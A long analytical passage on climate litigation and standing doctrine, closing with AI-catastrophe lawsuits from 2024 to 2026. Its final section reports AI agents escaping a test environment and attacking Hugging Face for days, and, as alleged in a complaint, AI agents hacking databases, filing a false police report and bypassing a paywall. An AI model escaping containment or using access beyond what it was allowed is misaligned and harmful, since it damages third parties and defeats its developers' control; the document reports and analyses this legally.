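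The International Court of Justice found that the accumulation of greenhouse gases was already causing significant harm, including through rising seas and extreme weather, so it did not have to apply precaution to a danger that experts dispute. The opinion therefore gives no example of how much a state must do about a catastrophe that is only plausible. It also does not address whether the duty extends to dangers outside the environment, such as those from artificial intelligence.

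### Responsibility when every country contributes

Several governments argued that climate change has too many causes for anyone to hold one state responsible. The International Court of Justice responded in its opinion by distinguishing a state's responsibility for its own conduct from its responsibility for a particular loss.

A state's responsibility depends on whether it has breached a duty. Emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful, but a state may act unlawfully if it fails to take appropriate measures to protect the climate. The judges said this failure could include producing fossil fuels, subsidising them or licensing exploration. A state is also responsible for failing to regulate private companies, so nobody has to show that a company acted on the state's behalf.

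Even when many states have polluted, an injured state may bring a claim against any one whose unlawful conduct damaged the climate, without involving all the others. Scientists can estimate each country's past and present emissions, and a court can divide responsibility for the damage. The judges took this idea from their 2022 ruling on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for damage during a war in which several forces took part.

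A claim for a particular loss also needs proof of causation. Some governments told the court that such proof was impossible, while others wanted it to presume the link. The judges rejected both positions and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and the damage. A claimant must take two steps:

1. Show that climate change caused the event or trend, such as a heatwave or flood. Science can often answer this.
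2. Show how far a particular state, or group of states, is responsible for the resulting damage. A court must decide this on the facts of each case.

The judges admitted that the causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution. They did not work through an example, so nobody yet knows how large a share of emissions would satisfy the second step.

The court also left open the date from which states can be liable. A state breaks the law only if the duty existed when it acted, and whether it did may depend on when scientists understood the danger. About 58% of human greenhouse gas emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. If a later court counted only what states did from 1990 onward, most of those emissions would fall outside any claim.

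### Which states are injured

The General Assembly had asked about states that are "injured or specially affected" by climate change or "particularly vulnerable" to it. Lawyers usually explain these terms using the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

Under those articles, a state is injured if another state breaks a duty owed to it individually. If the duty is owed to a group of states, or to all of them, a state is injured if it is specially affected, meaning that the breach affects it in a way that sets it apart from the rest. The commission gives the example of pollution on the high seas that reaches one country's beaches.

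The International Court of Justice held that specially affected and particularly vulnerable states have, in principle, the same remedies as other injured states. Small island states face greater harm than most countries, which may make their damage easier to prove, but their vulnerability does not give them additional rights.

Uninjured states are hard to identify. The judges observed that climate change affects every state but did not explain how much worse off a country must be to count as specially affected. The European Court of Human Rights had the same problem with individuals and responded with a very strict test. The distinction matters less at the International Court of Justice, because uninjured states can complain too.

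### How an uninjured state can complain

In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia. The judges split evenly, and the president cast the deciding vote. The judgment stated that international law did not then recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

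Four years later the court accepted that a state owes some obligations, called *erga omnes*, to all other states together, so all have a legal interest in them. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, because both countries were parties to the UN convention against torture. The court did not consider whether Belgium had a special interest of its own.

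In 2025 the judges applied this reasoning to the atmosphere, which they described as a common good that all states have an interest in protecting. Any party to the climate treaties may complain if another party fails to meet its main obligations to cut emissions, and any state, whether or not it has joined those treaties, may complain about a breach of the customary duty to prevent significant harm.

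The statement about customary law was the bolder of the two. In the Belgian case and The Gambia's later genocide case against Myanmar, the complaining state could rely on a treaty that both sides had joined. The judges relied on the commission's articles for custom and dealt with the whole subject in five paragraphs.

The remedies depend on whether the complaining state is injured:

| A state may ask for | If injured | If uninjured |
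|---|---|---|
| An end to the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantees that the breach will not recur | Yes | Yes |
| Reparation for itself | Yes, with proof of damage and causation | No |
| Reparation for others | Not addressed | Yes, for the injured state or the people the duty protects |

An uninjured state, like Urgenda or the Swiss women's association, can enforce a duty for the benefit of others.

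A state with the right to complain may still have no court that can hear its complaint. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, have not accepted it for disputes in general. The UN climate convention makes it optional for members to accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the convention.

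### What still requires harm

The International Court of Justice did not need a victim to state the duty, and a state can breach it without proven damage to anyone, for example by failing to assess a large oil project or to regulate emissions with enough care. The state must then stop the breach and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again. The judges said these consequences apply "irrespective of the existence of harm".

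One sentence in the United Nations text is hard to reconcile with this, since it describes the unlawful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system". The wording probably follows the General Assembly's question, which covered only states that had caused such harm. Elsewhere the judges wrote that a state is responsible for an unlawful act "whether the act causes harm or not".

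Reparation is different. An injured state must prove its damage and the causal link before it can obtain any of the following:

- restitution, such as rebuilding infrastructure or restoring an ecosystem;
- compensation for losses that a court can value in money;
- satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

If the damage is certain but its extent is not, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum it considers fair. The claimant then needs less proof of the amount but must still prove that the defendant caused the damage.

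Reparation also requires a breach. The judges declined to consider compensation for harm from lawful activities, and they did not accept the "polluter pays" principle as part of the applicable law. Under the opinion, a country that had taken all the care the law requires would owe no reparation, even if its emissions had contributed to a flood.

An island state can therefore demand that others cut their emissions before the sea takes its land. To obtain compensation for lost land, it would have to prove the loss and show who was responsible.

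### Individuals and people not yet born

The second question also asked about the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals". The International Court of Justice held that the general law on state responsibility does not entitle individuals to bring claims. Any such right depends on particular treaties, such as human rights conventions, so the strict Strasbourg test for victims is unaffected. The judges also left the territorial reach of each human rights treaty to its own terms, so the rule on territorial jurisdiction that defeated most of *Duarte Agostinho* is unaffected too.

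The Court held that human rights law obliges states to protect the climate. An individual who can bring a claim under a human rights treaty may seek reparation, but must also prove damage and causation.

The judges addressed future generations in the opinion through intergenerational equity, the idea that living people are trustees who should pass on decent living conditions. They treated it as a guide to interpreting other rules and said it could not displace or go beyond those rules. A government must take the interests of future people into account when it decides on climate policy. The judges did not say that future people hold rights or that anyone may sue on their behalf, and they did not separately answer the General Assembly's question about what states owe to future individuals. Their conclusion on reparation mentions only "injured States".

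### The Inter-American Court goes further

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, had adopted its own opinion on climate change two months earlier, on 29 May 2025. Chile and Colombia had requested it in January 2023. The court received more than 260 written submissions from over 600 participants, according to its press release (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). Many more people and organisations took part than could do so in The Hague.

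*Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an official summary from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, recognises each person's right to a healthy climate, meaning one free of dangerous human interference. The right also has a collective side, which protects the shared interest of present and future generations of people and other species. A state that breaks its duties to protect the climate "necessarily" harms this shared interest.

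A breach of the collective right is therefore already an injury, and a claimant would not need a separate one. The Inter-American judges also want remedies to benefit future people and nature as well as people alive now. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, treated future generations as a reason to interpret the law in a certain way. Unborn people still need someone living to go to court for them, and according to the summary, governments should create ways to include their interests in climate policy.

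The two opinions also differ on cross-border claims. The Inter-American judges repeated their view that people abroad come under a state's jurisdiction if something it did at home caused the violation of their rights. The European Court of Human Rights had rejected jurisdiction on that basis in *Duarte Agostinho* the year before.

Liliana Ávila García, a litigator at the environmental law organisation AIDA, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Climate Justice Unlocked* (2026) that the procedural changes matter most. On her account, the Inter-American opinion lets organisations sue for whole communities without proving direct harm to each person. They need only show that a state created or tolerated a significant risk and that people were exposed to it. Courts may also presume that a state's emissions damage the climate and that this damage endangers people, if the climate panel's reports support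 the link.

The Inter-American presumption, as Ávila García describes it, links emissions to a risk. The International Court of Justice refused to presume causation when discussing what a state must prove to receive reparation for a specific loss, so the two positions need not conflict.

She also credits the opinion with reversing the burden of proof, but the sentence she quotes concerns governments that refuse to release information, so it does not by itself establish a general reversal. As she acknowledges, the opinion is not self-executing. Lawyers will have to persuade judges to adopt each of these rules in actual cases.

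### What governments and courts have done since

Two national rulings had cited the International Court of Justice's opinion by October 2026, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times, *Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (2026). One was the Bonaire judgment. The other was a Paris court's order that the oil company TotalEnergies include emissions from the use of its products in a plan it must publish on the risks of its business. Both rulings were under appeal.

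It is hard to know how much the opinion influenced either. The Bonaire ruling rested on the European Convention, and the idea that each country must do its part goes back to *Urgenda*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026) finds that a growing number of national courts hold governments responsible for inadequate emission cuts without necessarily requiring proof of a direct causal link to environmental harm. This is consistent with the ICJ's distinction between breach and reparation, but the practice began before the opinion.

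Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly for political support in February 2026, with a draft resolution that called for full compensation (PINA, *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation*, 2026). On 20 May, after intense discussion and several proposed amendments, the General Assembly adopted a resolution backing the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. A UN News report on allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The original request for the opinion had passed without a vote, so some governments that had not opposed the request were unwilling to endorse the opinion itself.

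The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will encourage stronger action and serve as a reference point in future lawsuits. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either, and some of the largest oil- and gas-producing countries voted against this one.

Critics can point to what governments have done since the opinion. AFP reported that Europe and the United States had been scaling back their climate policies, and that observers expected little progress on fossil fuels at COP31, the UN climate conference in November 2026. New Zealand's government had changed the law to block a Maori activist's lawsuit against six companies. Vanuatu was still arguing during the conference that the opinion had to guide the negotiations, as the headline of PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) shows.

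Another criticism concerns the court's reasoning. The title of *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*, a commentary from the Belgian research centre CeDIE, suggests a mixed verdict, and its subtitle calls the court's interpretation of the law "ambitious but formalistic". The judges discussed general duties at length without saying which countries had broken them.

That restraint came from the form of the proceedings, which had no claimant or defendant, so the court could not order anyone to cut emissions or pay. The opinion can change a government's conduct only if other governments press for it or judges elsewhere rely on the opinion. Fifteen months after the opinion, AFP could name only two rulings that had cited it.

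## Why courts ask for a harmed claimant, and when the demand decided the case

Most courts require a claimant who has suffered from climate change, but the International Court of Justice set out states' climate obligations without one. Judges and scholars have defended the requirement on several grounds, some of which are really objections to the court order a claimant wants.

### Evidence and a real opponent

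One traditional reason for requiring a harmed claimant is that an injured person makes a good litigant. In a 1962 case about unequal voting districts, the US Supreme Court wrote that a personal stake produces the "concrete adverseness" judges need to decide difficult constitutional questions. William Fletcher's *The Structure of Standing* (1988) quotes this and a 1924 warning by Felix Frankfurter, a law professor who later joined the Court, that advisory opinions "move in an unreal atmosphere".

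Antonin Scalia wanted stricter rules on standing, but he did not accept that they produce good opponents. Scalia (1983), in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element*, called the doctrine "remarkably ill designed" for that purpose, because the best opponents are often national organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which care intensely about a legal question but must first find an individual with some small stake in it. His opinion in *Lujan* nine years later illustrates this, since a plane ticket to Sri Lanka would not have improved anyone's argument about the Endangered Species Act. The International Court of Justice also heard sharply opposed views from Tuvalu and OPEC without any claimant.

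The point about evidence is stronger, because an injury that has already happened gives a judge something to examine, while the opponents of the particle collider could offer only a theory that most physicists rejected. But if the harm is irreversible, this evidence comes too late to prevent it. Scalia quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's praise for a system in which courts correct legislators' errors only "to meet a real want". Waiting for the harm works for an unlawful fine, which the government can pay back. But Judge Staton argued in her *Juliana* dissent that a court that waits for an ice sheet to collapse can only decide who was to blame.

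Courts still need evidence, but the objection means that they must sometimes accept forecasts and agreed science in place of proof of a past injury, as the Dutch courts did.

### Scalia's case for leaving shared harms to politics

Scalia's main argument was about the separation of powers. When one person complains about another's conduct, he wrote, the natural question is "What's it to you?" He thought courts existed to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, so someone whom a law commands or restrains can always challenge it.

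A person who complains that the government has failed to regulate somebody else has lost only what every citizen loses when officials ignore the law. If they care more than their neighbours do, they should try to persuade their neighbours. A court should step in only if the failure hurts them more than other people, as it would hurt a worker in a factory where officials had waived the safety rules.

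The decision Scalia criticized most was *SCRAP* (1973). A group of law students had challenged a surcharge on rail freight, claiming that it would make recycled goods more expensive, which would lead people to recycle less and leave more litter in the parks the students used. They also said the surcharge would pollute the air they breathed. The Supreme Court let them sue and suggested that anyone who breathed the country's air could sue too.

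Scalia answered that a harm affecting "all who breathe" would surely get a fair hearing in ordinary politics. He thought some injuries were so widely shared that even Congress could not give people the right to sue over them. The Supreme Court did not go as far as Scalia when it let Massachusetts sue over its coastline.

Scalia did not deny that a harm everyone shares is still a harm. He thought that a majority could protect itself without the courts, so his argument depends on whether that is true.

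### Sunstein's answer

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it was often false. *What's Standing After Lujan?* (Sunstein 1992) pointed out that a large group of people who each lose a little may find it too hard to organise, while a regulated industry is a minority with excellent access to government. Sunstein saw suits by ordinary citizens as a way for Congress to correct this imbalance. Scalia's distinction also fails to explain why companies can always challenge regulations, because the cost of a regulation often falls on consumers, and nearly everyone is a consumer.

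Scalia and Sunstein disagreed most sharply about laws that officials do not enforce. Scalia thought it "a good thing" that some laws get lost in the bureaucracy, and gave the example of bans on Sunday trading, which officials stopped enforcing long before legislatures repealed them. Sunstein replied that a plaintiff who asks an agency to obey a statute is asking for something the majority has already voted for. He could not see why such a suit would upset the president's powers if the plaintiff had no plane ticket, but not if she had one.

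Sunstein also argued that the injury requirement is a recent invention. The Constitution does not mention it, and both England and the early United States allowed "strangers" to bring some suits, including *qui tam* actions, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. By his count, the Supreme Court had discussed standing as a limit under Article III 117 times by July 1992, 109 of them after 1965. The phrase "injury in fact" first appeared in 1970. He admitted that such counts are crude, since earlier judges could have applied the same idea under another name.

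This argument is persuasive against *Lujan*, where Congress had said that "any person" could sue. It helps the plaintiffs in *Juliana* much less, because they relied on the Constitution rather than a statute. Sunstein thought judges should hesitate to use the Constitution against elected bodies, and found it "especially implausible" that a constitutional duty owed to the public as a whole creates rights for private individuals. He even thought the *SCRAP* students should have lost, because Congress had not given them a right to sue.

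Sunstein's most useful suggestion for people who fear a future disaster is to describe the injury as a risk. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a rejected applicant to medical school could not prove that he would have got in without the affirmative action programme he challenged. The Supreme Court found an injury anyway, because the university had not let him compete for all 100 places. Similarly, nobody can prove that cleaner air will save a particular Californian from lung disease, but it certainly lowers the risk. Sunstein acknowledged that almost everyone can claim an injury of this kind, so he wanted courts to wait for a clear statement from Congress before they accepted the broadest versions.

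### People without a vote

Scalia also favored deferring to elected bodies because judges would be bad at deciding what is good for the public. They come from a highly educated elite and do not answer to voters. He thought that strict enforcement of environmental law had been popular at universities such as Harvard and Yale, but not among Detroit's factory workers or West Virginia's miners.

This assumes that the people harmed can vote. Many of the *Juliana* plaintiffs were too young to vote when they sued, and the Bangladeshis and Nepalis who challenged German law could not vote in German elections. People not yet born are even worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance in which we can damage the lives of people in the distant future, but they can do almost nothing to affect ours. Scalia himself held that courts exist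 to protect people whom the majority can safely ignore, and these groups seem to fit that description well.

American law has not drawn that conclusion. The trial judge in *Juliana* was sympathetic to the plaintiffs but, according to the Ninth Circuit, still held that age is not a "suspect class", meaning a group that courts protect with special care. It is also hard to say what judges should do for people without a vote. A judge cannot work out from their lack of a vote how much today's voters should give up, and future people did not choose the judge either. The German and South Korean courts dealt with this fairly well by ordering parliament to fill a gap in its targets and letting it choose the figures.

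### Orders and caseloads

In *Juliana* the majority objected that a judge would have to supervise national energy policy for decades. Lifson and Bustos (2020) responded, as Judge Staton had, by pointing to court-supervised school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a school district is much easier to oversee than an economy.

This is a reason to refuse certain orders and has little to do with who requests them. The flooding of Levi D.'s home did not make a national plan any easier to supervise. The Norwegian environmental groups named no victim, yet they obtained a simple ruling that three oil permits were invalid. American courts nevertheless treat both the order and the claimant as questions of standing. Elliott's *The Functions of Standing* finds that the Supreme Court has used the doctrine for at least three separate purposes, all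 in the name of the separation of powers. A dismissal for lack of standing may therefore have nothing to do with whether anyone was harmed.

Caseload is a more practical worry. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit predicted "a flood of new litigation" over the environment, and seemed to welcome it. The figures Sunstein collected on citizen suits under the Clean Water Act show one suit in 1978, 16 in 1982 and 62 in 1983. From 1984 to 1988 people gave notice of more than 800 suits, or roughly 160 a year for the whole country, which a large court system can manage. That number would be a heavier burden for a single international court, but such a court can hear one association in place of thousands of its members.

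### Why it is hard to wrong someone who does not exist yet

Suppose a court wanted to protect people who will be born in the next century. It would face a puzzle that philosophers call the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* uses climate policy as one of its examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If our parents had conceived a child a month later, or probably even a second later, somebody else would have been born.
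2. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million births.
3. The people alive in 2200 after a century of high emissions will therefore be different individuals from those who would have lived if governments had cut emissions.
4. If their lives are worth living, high emissions have not made any of them worse off, because without those emissions they would not exist.
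5. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, then high emissions did not wrong the people of 2200.

Most philosophers think this argument contains a mistake, because its conclusion would excuse almost any damage to the distant future. Derek Parfit, who did most to develop the problem, imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. He thought the community clearly had a reason not to do this, even though no particular descendant could complain of being worse off.

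The non-identity problem undermines both injury and redressability. A claimant born in 2150 could not say that an earlier order to cut emissions would have improved her life, because under that order someone else would have been born instead of her.

One solution is to judge policies by how well people live, whoever they turn out to be. The simplest version of this view adds up everyone's well-being, so it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with very good lives.

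Another solution is to say that an act harms people if it leaves them below some decent minimum, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This suits human rights law, which mostly protects basic interests such as life and health. It would cover someone born into famine, but not someone whose life is comfortable but poorer than it might have been.

Another doubt about rights for future people comes from the theory that a right belongs only to someone who can enforce it or give it up, since people in the distant future can do neither against us. The rival theory requires only that a right protect an interest, which fits better with how the law treats infants. Being unable to name future people also does not matter, because anyone who exists will need food and water.

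This problem does not affect people already born, so it does not weaken the claims of the Dutch residents, the German students or the Swiss women. It mainly affects courts that would give unborn individuals rights of their own. A duty held by the living, such as the one the German constitution imposes on the state, avoids the problem because nobody has to show that a particular future person is worse off.

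Human extinction makes the difficulty worse. People who never come to exist are not there to be harmed, and few philosophers think anyone has a right to be born. The living people whom extinction would kill would have the clearest legal complaint.

### Testing the common summary

According to a common summary of the climate cases, courts demanded concrete claimants who had already suffered harm. The main cases compare as follows:

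| Case | Who applied | Was present personal harm required? | Was it found? | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | A foundation, for current residents | No | The courts found a serious threat to residents in general | A duty to protect life and home, and a 25% minimum drawn from targets that governments had endorsed |
| *Juliana* | 21 young people, an environmental group and a guardian for future generations | Yes, or imminent harm | Yes, for at least some plaintiffs | A federal court could not order or supervise the plan |
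| *Held* | 16 young people | Personal injury, though Montana also accepts a threatened one | Yes, after a trial | An express constitutional right, and a state law that a judge could strike down |
| *Neubauer* | Young Germans, people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and two associations | A present effect on the complainant's own rights, but no physical harm | Yes, for the complainants in Germany, as a threat to their later freedom | Parliament had no adequate plan for the years after 2030 |
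| *KlimaSeniorinnen*: the four women | Four women with health complaints | Severe personal harm or risk, and a pressing need for protection | No | They did not meet the test for individuals |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*: the association | An association of older women | No, but it had to represent people under threat | Heatwaves threatened its members | Switzerland had gaps in its targets and no carbon budget |
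| ICJ opinion | The UN General Assembly | Not to state the duty; damage is required for reparation | Harm to the climate system, but no individual's injury | Climate treaties and the customary duty to prevent significant harm |

Only the four Swiss women lost because their own harm or need was not serious enough. The *Juliana* plaintiffs had the kind of injury the summary describes but still lost. Urgenda and the Swiss association won without having suffered an injury themselves.

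The table understates the effect of the demand because it includes only well-known cases. *Lujan* and *Clapper* ended when the plaintiffs could not show an imminent injury, and the six young Norwegians later failed the same test the Swiss women had failed. Nobody can count the people who never sued because a lawyer told them they had no standing. The summary describes fairly well what American federal courts require, but it poorly explains who won the climate cases.

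### Which question decided each case

To decide whether a claimant has standing, a court asks whether harm has occurred, whether the claimant suffered it, whether the defendant caused it, whether a court can relieve it, and whether courts should decide the matter at all.

In *Urgenda* the hardest question was whether emissions policy was a matter for the court. Dutch law on collective actions had settled whose harm counted, and the state admitted the danger. The judgment of the Hoge Raad (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court, records that by the appeal the two sides agreed on the country's targets for 2030 and 2050. They disagreed only about the 2020 target and whether judges could set a minimum.

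The majority in *Juliana* officially dismissed the suit because a court could not redress the harm. Whether courts should decide the matter at all was nearly as important, since the majority first spent pages on political question cases, as Hayes and Peltz point out. In *Held*, the Montana constitution had made the environment a matter for the courts, and a judge could relieve the violation by striking down a law.

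*Neubauer* is the only one of the six cases in which the main difficulty was whether harm had occurred. The young Germans won by showing that a future restriction could affect their rights now. Of the five questions, whether the harm was their own comes closest to explaining why the four Swiss women failed, but they failed mainly over how severe it was, which none of the questions quite covers. Once the association took over, the dispute moved to whether climate policy was for the court to decide, which was the main point of Judge Eicke's dissent.

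No claimant came before the International Court of Justice, so none of the five questions decided its opinion.

### More victims than the law required

Lawyers in these cases often presented more personal harm than they needed. Urgenda did not need the 886 individuals it also represented. One injured plaintiff would have been enough in *Juliana*, but the complaint described psychological harm, spoiled recreation, worsened illnesses and damaged property among twenty-one people. The Swiss women needed their medical certificates for their own complaint, which failed, but figures on deaths in hot summers were more useful for the association.

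Some of this was a sensible precaution, because climate cases last for years and a claimant may die, as Ruth Schaub did, or move away, as Damien Carême did.

The rest was presumably meant to persuade judges and the public. Nobody can know how well it worked, because the same case can't be tried again without the children or the grandmothers. Judge Hurwitz called the young Americans' evidence compelling but dismissed their suit. The judges who ruled against governments mostly wrote about targets, carbon budgets and missing plans.

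In *Ensuring Climate Litigants' Standing*, Simon (2024) advises American climate plaintiffs to base the court order they seek on standards that the political branches have already accepted, and to bring in states as fellow plaintiffs. Both steps are meant to convince a judge that a court can help, which the *Juliana* plaintiffs failed to do.

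## Lawsuits over AI catastrophe, 2024 to 2026

An AI catastrophe would be death on a very large scale, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems. American judges began handling suits about this danger in 2024, a few weeks after the Swiss women's association won in Strasbourg. The plaintiffs have sued companies rather than governments, under nuisance, product liability and consumer protection law rather than human rights law. In federal court they must meet the same standing requirement as the climate plaintiffs, and judges dismissed two early complaints.

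### "Could" and "may" in Hawaii

In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a suit over the use of personal data to train AI models. The plaintiffs also wrote at length about the risks of AI to humanity. The judge accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns for society, but told them that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge was objecting to complaints full of policy grievances, and the remark did not settle whether a person who fears an AI catastrophe has suffered an injury.

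The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii took up that question in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on 17 September 2025. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, had sued OpenAI that May and represented himself. He had earlier tried and failed to get AI safety legislation introduced in the state. He wanted an order barring OpenAI from offering its products there until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. His claims were public nuisance, defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and breach of the public trust.

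Hunt wrote that he was trying to prevent "imminent and potentially irreversible harm", and he quoted warnings from AI experts and from OpenAI's own leaders. But he wrote that professional jobs in Hawaii "could face" disruption, that tourism there faced "potential disruption", and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge. The judge emphasised the conditional verbs in these sentences. Under *Clapper*, a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and she found only speculation about economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

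This part of the ruling is narrow. The judge listed harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker protection for Hawaiian culture, but she did not analyse whether AI could kill people on a large scale. She also did not discuss the milder "substantial risk" standard that the *Clapper* majority had left open in a footnote, which a plaintiff with an estimate of the danger might try to meet. Hunt had offered no estimate of the danger to himself.

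### Expertise is not a personal stake

Hunt also had to show that the harm would affect him in a personal and individual way. He relied on his specialist knowledge of AI safety and his years of advocacy. In response, the judge cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision in which a man with computer expertise had challenged the American capability to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. That court had called the man's professional insight irrelevant because knowing more about a danger does not increase a person's exposure to it.

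The judge added that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. Taken literally, this test is stricter than the one in *Juliana*, where the Ninth Circuit accepted injuries that many other people shared. The stricter test made no difference here, since Hunt had not described any particular effect on his own life.

Hunt argued that the Hawaii Supreme Court accepts experts long involved in a public issue as plaintiffs. The federal judge did not dispute this, but held that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test for standing. All five of Hunt's claims were under state law, and he had chosen to sue in federal court.

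### An order against one company

OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. Agreement about the danger had helped Urgenda a great deal in the Netherlands, but it did not help Hunt, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also found that the order he sought would not solve the problem. Other companies with comparable AI systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt replied that relief against a major contributor had been enough in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The court distinguished that case, as the *Juliana* majority had, because Congress had given Hunt no procedural right.

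Greenhouse gases and AI also differ in a way the judge did not discuss. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that one emitter avoids slightly reduces the damage, whereas the benefit of stopping one AI developer depends on what the others do next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

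1 − 0.99⁵ = about 4.9%

If a court stops one of the five, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.99⁴ = about 3.9%

The danger falls by a fifth, which resembles the partial relief that the Supreme Court accepted as enough in the Massachusetts case. But if the first company's customers, staff and investors move to the other four and speed up those companies' work, the danger might not fall at all.

Hunt's proposed order was weaker still. It would have kept ChatGPT out of Hawaii, but OpenAI could have kept developing its models and selling them everywhere else, so the order would not have made an AI system less likely to escape human control in California.

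The judge dismissed the public trust claim for good, because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, and Hunt had sued neither. She thought he could conceivably describe a real injury, so she let him rewrite the other four claims by 8 October 2025. She warned him that another failure to establish standing might end the case. She did not rule on OpenAI's argument that the dispute was a political question.

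### A break-in with a named victim

Hunt's lawsuit was about things that AI systems might do. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed was closed off, but they got out, reached the internet and spent days attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face published its own findings, as Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, so the main facts are not in dispute.

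In a letter to OpenAI that August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that the company had run the test without the filters that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking, and had not checked that the environment was isolated. The attorneys general of fourteen other states joined the letter. The coalition told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama then opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the coalition had demanded a halt to all such tests until OpenAI could show that it could control them.

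Hugging Face would have little trouble showing standing, since an intrusion into a company's computers is a past, concrete injury to that company. But a campaigner who was not hacked cannot sue over the intrusion in federal court. Hugging Face might be content with compensation and better security, and it has no obligation to ask a judge to stop AI development on everyone else's behalf.

### Four nonprofits ask for a freeze

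On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit.

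According to Hetzscholdt, the groups want the court to forbid the companies:

- to develop or deploy any AI system more capable than their most advanced ones on the day of the filing;
- to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at building more capable AI.

A judge could enforce these prohibitions without writing a plan for a whole industry, the task that troubled the majority in *Juliana*. But someone would have to decide when one system is "more capable" than another. This is harder than comparing a country's emissions, which are a single total in tonnes, because an AI system may improve at programming and get worse at something else.

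The nonprofits rely on recent incidents as well as forecasts. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they begin with the Hugging Face intrusion, and allege that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also allege that the defendants' AI agents:

- tried to hack the digital library of the University of New Mexico;
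- gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database;
- sent a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- bypassed a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia.

None of these incidents killed anyone or came close to a permanent loss of control. They matter as evidence of whether the companies can control their systems, whereas opponents of the particle collider could not point to a smaller accident of the same kind.

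The groups quote the companies and their executives to show how much worse things could get. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 25% that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Google's AI laboratory published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

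These statements vary in value as evidence. Altman's is more than ten years old and sounds partly like a joke, since he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction. The registration statement that Anthropic filed with US securities regulators in November 2026 may be more useful. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in it that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but they also face legal consequences for false statements in them.

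### What law a freeze would enforce

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. It lets courts treat a breach of some other law as unfair competition, and it allows an order against a company that only proposes to break the law. The nonprofits name five practices that they call unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

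1. letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
2. developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

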